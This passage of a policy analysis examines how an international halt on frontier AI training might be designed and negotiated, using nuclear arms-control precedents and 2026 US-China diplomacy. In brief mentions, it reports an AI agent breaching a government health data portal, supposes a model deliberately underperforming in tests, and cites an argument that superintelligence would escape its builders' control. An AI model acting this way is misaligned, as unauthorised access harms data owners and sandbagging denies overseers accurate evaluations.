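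Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether such a pledge changes what a state does. Sweden had studied how to build a nuclear bomb but gave up the option before it ratified the NPT in 1970, so the treaty mostly recorded a decision it had already made. The inspections that followed still made the decision harder to reverse in secret. South Korea ratified in 1975 while it was secretly pursuing a bomb. Ratification did not end that work, and American pressure did much more to stop it.

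Nuclear-weapon-free zones are closer to a promise not to host. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, including weapons that belong to outside powers. Hosting was a real possibility, because the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. But the states whose promises mattered most were among the last to be fully bound. Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, were not fully bound until 1994, three years after they set up a joint inspection agency, and Cuba did not ratify the treaty until 2002.

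New Zealand's refusal to host nuclear-armed ships had practical effects. In 1985 it turned away an American warship that might have been carrying nuclear weapons, and in 1987 it made its nuclear-free policy law. American naval visits stopped, and the United States suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand. A country that refused to host AI training for an important ally or trading partner might face similar retaliation. If both the United States and China belonged to the agreement, it would be much easier for the country to refuse either of them.

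### Paying for actions that inspectors can see

The NPT's inspectors check facilities and materials because they cannot check intentions. Scher and colleagues report that the inspectors monitor over 700 declared nuclear facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. An AI agreement could likewise pay states for what they do with chips and data centres.

| What the state does | What inspectors check | What it receives |
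|---|---|---|
| Passes a law against hosting prohibited runs | The law, and whether officials can enter and close a site | A grant to train and equip its own inspectors |
| Registers its large clusters | Serial numbers, during unannounced visits | Approval to import replacement chips |
| Keeps prohibited runs out of its data centres | Customer records, cabling and re-run samples of work | Regular payments for lost business |
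| Controls re-exports | Whether imported chips are still where the register puts them | Faster approval of the next shipment |
| Stays out of frontier training as its abilities grow | New data centres, chip purchases and recruitment | Payments that rise in later years |

Thailand already uses a similar method for electricity. The Nation's *Thailand tightens data centre rules as AI demand grows* (2026) reports that large data-centre investors must provide a bank guarantee of 4.5 million baht for each megawatt they reserve. They recover half when they use 50% of the proposed power and the rest when they use 70%. A 100-megawatt site would need a guarantee of 450 million baht, about $13 million. An AI agreement could require a similar guarantee from data-centre owners and release part of it each year that inspectors accounted for every chip. An owner who secretly sold chips would lose the remainder.

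The United States once planned to reward security commitments with chips. Under a rule published in January 2025, most countries would have had a default allocation equal to about 50,000 H100s, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A government that made satisfactory commitments could have received up to twice as many. The United States never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, so nobody learned whether governments would have kept those commitments. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), its replacement takes account of how well importing countries enforce export controls, which is closer to rewarding conduct.

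Chips are a risky reward because a state that received 50,000 more H100s for promising not to train would be better able to train, or to host someone else's training, if it later left the agreement. Computing time in a monitored data centre abroad would be safer, because the coalition could cut it off the day the state left. But it would be less attractive to a government that wanted its own industry, so the coalition might have to offer more of it.

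The island state would earn almost nothing under this schedule. The coalition might still want its signature, perhaps for its vote at the United Nations or to make states that refuse to sign look isolated. The coalition could pay for the signature as ordinary diplomacy, but should not count it when estimating how long the halt will last.

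## Whether the United States, China and other capable states would accept limits

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the leading models, so other countries' pledges would do little to delay AI development if those two governments refused to stop. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, hold talks and keep people involved in major military decisions, but they had not agreed to limit training.

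### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping settled the first two points in Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The governments set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with a meeting due in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Where the Chinese text uses the term AI, the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. Scher and colleagues use superintelligence to mean a system much smarter than humans. Neither government promised to prevent such a system.

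The consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can be used, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He suggests they might start with cases where an AI agent enters websites in the other country without permission. Australian authorities say an OpenAI agent has already breached a government health data portal in Australia.

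Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China on AI, told the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks, in which he also warned that the two sides "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. He did not propose a limit on what either side could train.

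Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

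Bessent announced the military understanding in a television interview the same day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Nobody outside the two governments can therefore tell which version they accepted. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

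The understanding extends an earlier one. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) reports that in November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. Both promises concern how commanders use AI, so a state could keep them while training the largest model it could afford.

Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It is not an international agreement, and it gives China no right to check whether the companies comply.

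### Why neither government wants to slow down

The Trump administration's main fear is falling behind China. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Bessent said on 8 September, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause". According to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he told a House committee that the administration wants "the optimal growth rate" and more open models, so that a few large laboratories can't shape regulation to suit themselves.

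Bessent is right that if the United States paused alone, it would lose its lead, probably within about six months. His claim that China would not pause is harder to judge, because neither government has publicly offered the other a mutual halt. Trump also objects to the form a mutual halt would take. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that AI has "some bad elements".

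Chinese officials talk about safety too, but they distrust Americans who ask for slower development. After Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, Beijing called it "fearmongering" and accused American laboratories of "malicious competition", the Straits Times reports. Victor Gao, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the American commentator Mark Beall recalls that a Chinese counterpart replied "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" when he described how the superpowers came to coordinate on nuclear weapons.

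Amodei's essay helps explain the suspicion. He promised to slow Anthropic's development of its most advanced models and asked Washington to coordinate an international effort, but also repeated his call for tighter controls on chips for China. The two requests fit together from an American point of view. If the United States leads by 7 points on Epoch's index and halves its usual pace of 14 points a year, a Chinese company that maintains the full pace will catch up in a year. An American laboratory that wants to slow down without losing its lead therefore needs China to slow down too. If China has not agreed to do so, chip controls are the most obvious way to force it. To Beijing, this looks like the leading country asking for a slowdown while holding back its rival.

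OpenAI and xAI joined the call to slow down, but Trump dismissed the warnings behind it as "a hoax". A slowdown would also achieve less than a halt. If every developer worked at half speed, the frontier would still rise by 14 points over two years, and public models would follow.

Scher and colleagues argue that neither country can win, because superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape its builder's control. Both governments should therefore prefer a joint halt to finishing first. A government that accepted this argument would care much less about whether it was ahead. Trump's and Bessent's public statements suggest that they do not accept it, and Xi's call for human control is too general to show whether he does.

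Many critics think a halt would be unenforceable even if both leaders wanted one. They have good reason to doubt limits on research or small fine-tuning runs, which inspectors could rarely check. Their objection is weaker against a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP at declared sites, which the two governments could test before relying on any stricter limit.

### How a cap can make second place permanent

If the United States and China adopted the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training now, OpenAI would keep GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic would keep Mythos 5.2. The Chinese developers Moonshot or Z.ai might otherwise match these models within months, but under the limit neither could lawfully train a large enough model to do so, and they would remain behind.

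How long a cap kept China in second place would depend on research. Training GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 66 times the cap. If the computation needed to match it kept falling by two-thirds each year, a training run within the cap could produce a model as capable as GPT-5 after about 3.8 years. If a research ban slowed that progress to a tenth of its usual speed, this would take about 38 years. Astra and Mythos 5.2 are more capable than GPT-5, so matching them should take longer. A research ban that kept the cap effective would therefore also keep China in second place.

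A higher cap creates the opposite problem, because it would leave Chinese developers plenty of room to advance. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would still be below the largest runs, since xAI appears to have used several times that for Grok 4. But Moonshot used only about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, so it could use 17 times as much computation on its next model without breaking the agreement. At the historical rate, better methods would take more than two and a half years to produce the same gain. Kimi K2.5 was already about level with GPT-5, so a model trained with that much more computation could pass today's frontier. American companies could also keep improving their models within the cap by using better methods.

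Whether a country would accept a frozen ranking depends partly on how it expects the race to go. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this would give up its chance of winning if it agreed to stop. If Chinese leaders expected to fall further behind, perhaps because of the new chip rules, they might be glad to freeze the gap at 7 points, but American leaders who shared that forecast would want to keep racing.

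If both governments expect the same result from the race, a freeze can improve the position of only one of them. Both can gain overall only if they also value avoiding the danger that a halt would prevent, or if each fears losing. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that present relations allow. That may be too pessimistic, since Trump promised joint guardrails two months later, but no details of them have been published yet.

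### Parity, staged limits and shared vetoes

Older arms control treaties openly ranked the states that signed them. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. In return, both countries promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan later resented the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The limits ended two years later.

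The United States was also unwilling to accept lower numbers for long. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze land-based intercontinental missile launchers at about 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. The Americans had more bombers and more advanced warheads, and the freeze was meant to last only five years. Congress still asked that future treaties not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union, and SALT II, signed in 1979, set equal ceilings. States may accept unequal limits for a while, especially with compensation, but an AI halt that might last decades would need a better way to deal with the inequality.

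The table compares four ways to divide the burden of a halt.

| Design | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same low cap at once | Larger training runs | Larger runs and its chance to catch up | Preserves the American lead |
| Equal chip holdings | About 86% of its computing power | Little or nothing | Washington would almost certainly refuse |
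| Catch-up period, then the same cap | Its lead | The chance to move ahead | Inspectors can't measure parity precisely |
| Leader withdraws its best models | The use of those models | The chance to train equivalents | Nobody can prove that all copies are gone |

The United States would have to give up about 86% of its computing power to match China's, based on the shares that Bogaart and colleagues report (72% for the United States and about 10% for China). Equal holdings would give both countries the same breakout time, which is the fairest result in theory. But the American government would have to ask companies to give up most of the chips that run their ordinary services, while their Chinese competitors kept theirs.

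A catch-up period is more promising. The United States would stop large training runs on the first day, while Chinese developers would continue under inspection until they reached the American level or, say, six months had passed. Both countries would then follow the low cap. The world's frontier would not move during the catch-up period, as long as the Chinese developers stopped once they had caught up.

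It would be difficult to stop Chinese development just as its models drew level with the American ones. Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index is uncertain by about 5 points, or about four months of frontier progress. A Chinese model could therefore be well ahead before inspectors were sure it had caught up. A developer could also make its model perform badly in tests to gain more time. Tests on specific dangerous tasks would show a model's level more clearly than an index, and a fixed end date would limit the benefit of cheating.

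The agreement would also have to forbid releasing the weights of any model trained during the catch-up period. If Moonshot matched Astra and then released the weights, the two governments would have created the public cyberattack tool that the halt was supposed to prevent. China might object that the ban takes away its companies' main way of competing abroad, and could ask for payment or guaranteed sales of inference in compensation.

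Limits could also tighten in stages, without a catch-up period. The countries might begin by reporting incidents, then declare their chips, then cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and lower the cap after a year of inspections. Each country would risk little at first and could stop if the other cheated. However, open-weight developers may match Astra within months, so a treaty that followed two years of incident reporting would come too late to stop them.

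Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first share control of the council and of approvals for larger training runs. Their shared vetoes would protect each country from being outvoted but would not make them equal in capability. If changing the cap needed both votes, the United States could keep its lead by voting no. China would be safer if the catch-up period began automatically, and the United States would be safer if it ended automatically.

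### Threatening to throttle trade

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think a fair offer will not be enough on its own, and conclude that the United States must also be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

Washington already restricts China's access to the most advanced chips, so it could threaten to withhold much more if it threatened trade as a whole. That threat could also give China a reason to accept limits sooner, when it would otherwise prefer to keep catching up.

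The offer of a catch-up period still matters, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a deal that left China in second place would cost it $100 billion a year, and restricted trade would cost it $200 billion a year. If China thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States would carry out its threat to restrict trade and keep it up, the expected cost of refusing is $60 billion a year. That is less than the cost of the deal, so China should refuse. If a catch-up period lowered the cost of the deal to $40 billion a year, China should accept it under the same threat.

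The 30% figure may be too high. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how the two countries rapidly raised trade and technology restrictions in 2025 and then negotiated to remove them. By the end of that year, the Trump administration was holding off on new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. Chinese leaders might therefore expect the United States to back down again.

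China can also restrict trade. It controls about 80% of several critical layers of the hardware supply chain, including rare-earth magnets, and it used its dominance in minerals as leverage in the 2025 tariff dispute. In September 2026, when the American and Chinese leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, the United States was still asking for rare-earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of losing trade had already shifted American chip policy in China's favour.

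Linking AI limits to trade could also damage the trade talks. The two governments set up a Board of Trade to bargain over goods that neither considers sensitive. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that this leaves AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". Threatening to cut soybean or machinery sales over training runs would bring the hardest dispute into a forum designed to avoid it.

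Even if the threat worked, a state that signed under pressure would have a strong reason to cheat, as China did after its first promises on missile exports. The threat is worth making only for a limit that inspectors can verify, and it should come with a clear statement of what China would receive for accepting. Without that statement, the threat would probably confirm the view that the United States talks about safety in order to win.

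### Chip controls as pressure and as a source of distrust

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to restrict Chinese access to certain advanced chips and servers in other countries, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the change.

The rules put pressure on Chinese developers by making it harder for them to rent chips abroad that they cannot buy at home. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence, but that Chinese companies have ordered few because they are building their own. He thinks their chips are "probably many years behind". Trump said he would accept selling no chips to China, but pointed out that China could then make them itself. If China succeeds, the controls will lose much of their value in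 a negotiation.

A restriction gives a negotiator leverage only if the other side believes it can get the restriction lifted. Bessent described continued American leadership as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which gives China little reason to expect that restraint would bring relief. If the controls are meant to keep China behind, a promise to stop training would not remove the reason for them.

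The United States could offer relief that was safer for both sides, for example by licensing H200s for Chinese data centres that accepted inspectors and kept their chips in small groups with slow connections. China could use the chips to serve customers, and the inspectors could confirm that the data centres were not training a frontier model. China would keep the chips if it left the agreement, so the first sale should be small. American sites would have to accept similar visits, because Chinese officials would otherwise see the offer as a demand for inspection in exchange for second-rate chips.

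A small exchange of this kind would also provide better evidence than speeches. If China refused inspected chips on fair terms, that would strengthen Bessent's prediction that it will not pause. If China accepted them and the United States then tightened the controls, other governments would have reason to doubt American promises.

### What other capable states would demand

A treaty led by two countries would remind others of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has two unequal classes of member. A state counts as a nuclear power only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified and could keep their weapons, while every other member had to promise never to get them.

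The other members received access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They also won a 25-year term for the treaty, with regular reviews, though the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. Many non-nuclear members still feel cheated because the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely, but none of the nuclear powers has joined it.

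An AI halt would be fairer than the NPT in one way, because the United States and China would also have to stop building. But they would keep the best models they already have, most of the chips and, under the MIRI draft, control of the council. Based on the shares Bogaart and colleagues report, a freeze on chip holdings would leave all other countries combined with about 18% of the computing power supplied since 2022.

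France, India, South Korea and the Gulf states have bargained over nuclear technology, missiles or chips, and their past behaviour suggests what each would ask for.

**France** would probably demand a vote on the limits. It refused to sign the NPT in 1968, although it qualified as a nuclear power, and joined only in 1992. It would also want to protect its own developer, Mistral, with a catch-up period if Chinese companies got one. Each extra catch-up period would delay the halt or add another place where a dangerous model could appear. Joint European training under inspection might be an acceptable compromise, because it would involve one training run instead of several.

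India has the strongest reason to reject a fixed cutoff date. It has never joined the NPT, which it calls discriminatory, and its 1974 nuclear test came too late to qualify it as a nuclear power under the treaty. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports let it buy civilian technology anyway, so Indian negotiators could reasonably conclude that holding out works. The Biden administration's tiered chip rule also gave India less access than close allies such as France and South Korea. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended better terms for India, Israel and Poland, and using chips to make deals with undecided states. For a country of more than 1.4 billion people, a freeze at present chip holdings would be worse than a cap on training runs. India would therefore probably ask for a rising allowance of chips for inference, or a large guaranteed share of supervised computing abroad.

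**South Korea** could ask for more than its own models would justify, because two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. They would lose a great deal of business under a freeze on chip purchases, so the government would want compensation or permission for them to keep selling replacements. It would also compare its terms with its neighbours'. South Koreans have long complained that the United States lets Japan reprocess nuclear fuel but hasn't let South Korea do the same. After 42 years of limits on its missiles, South Korea would probably want a written procedure for loosening any AI limit if North Korea gained a dangerous model.

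**The Gulf states** have more to gain from selling computing power than from training models. The United Arab Emirates would want a reliable supply of chips for its planned campus in Abu Dhabi, but Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he followed through, the Emirates would have little reason to trust an American offer of chips in return for inspections. They would probably want China, or the council as a whole, to guarantee the supply as well.

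The Emirates' 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States is another useful precedent. The Emirates gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing fuel, two routes to a bomb, in return for American nuclear cooperation. They could also seek new terms if another country in the Middle East got a better deal. A similar clause would let a Gulf state accept AI limits early without fearing that another state, such as Saudi Arabia, would get better terms by waiting. But if many states had such a clause, one generous concession to the last hold-out would let all of them ask for the same. The coalition would therefore have to decide on its largest offers before the first state signed.
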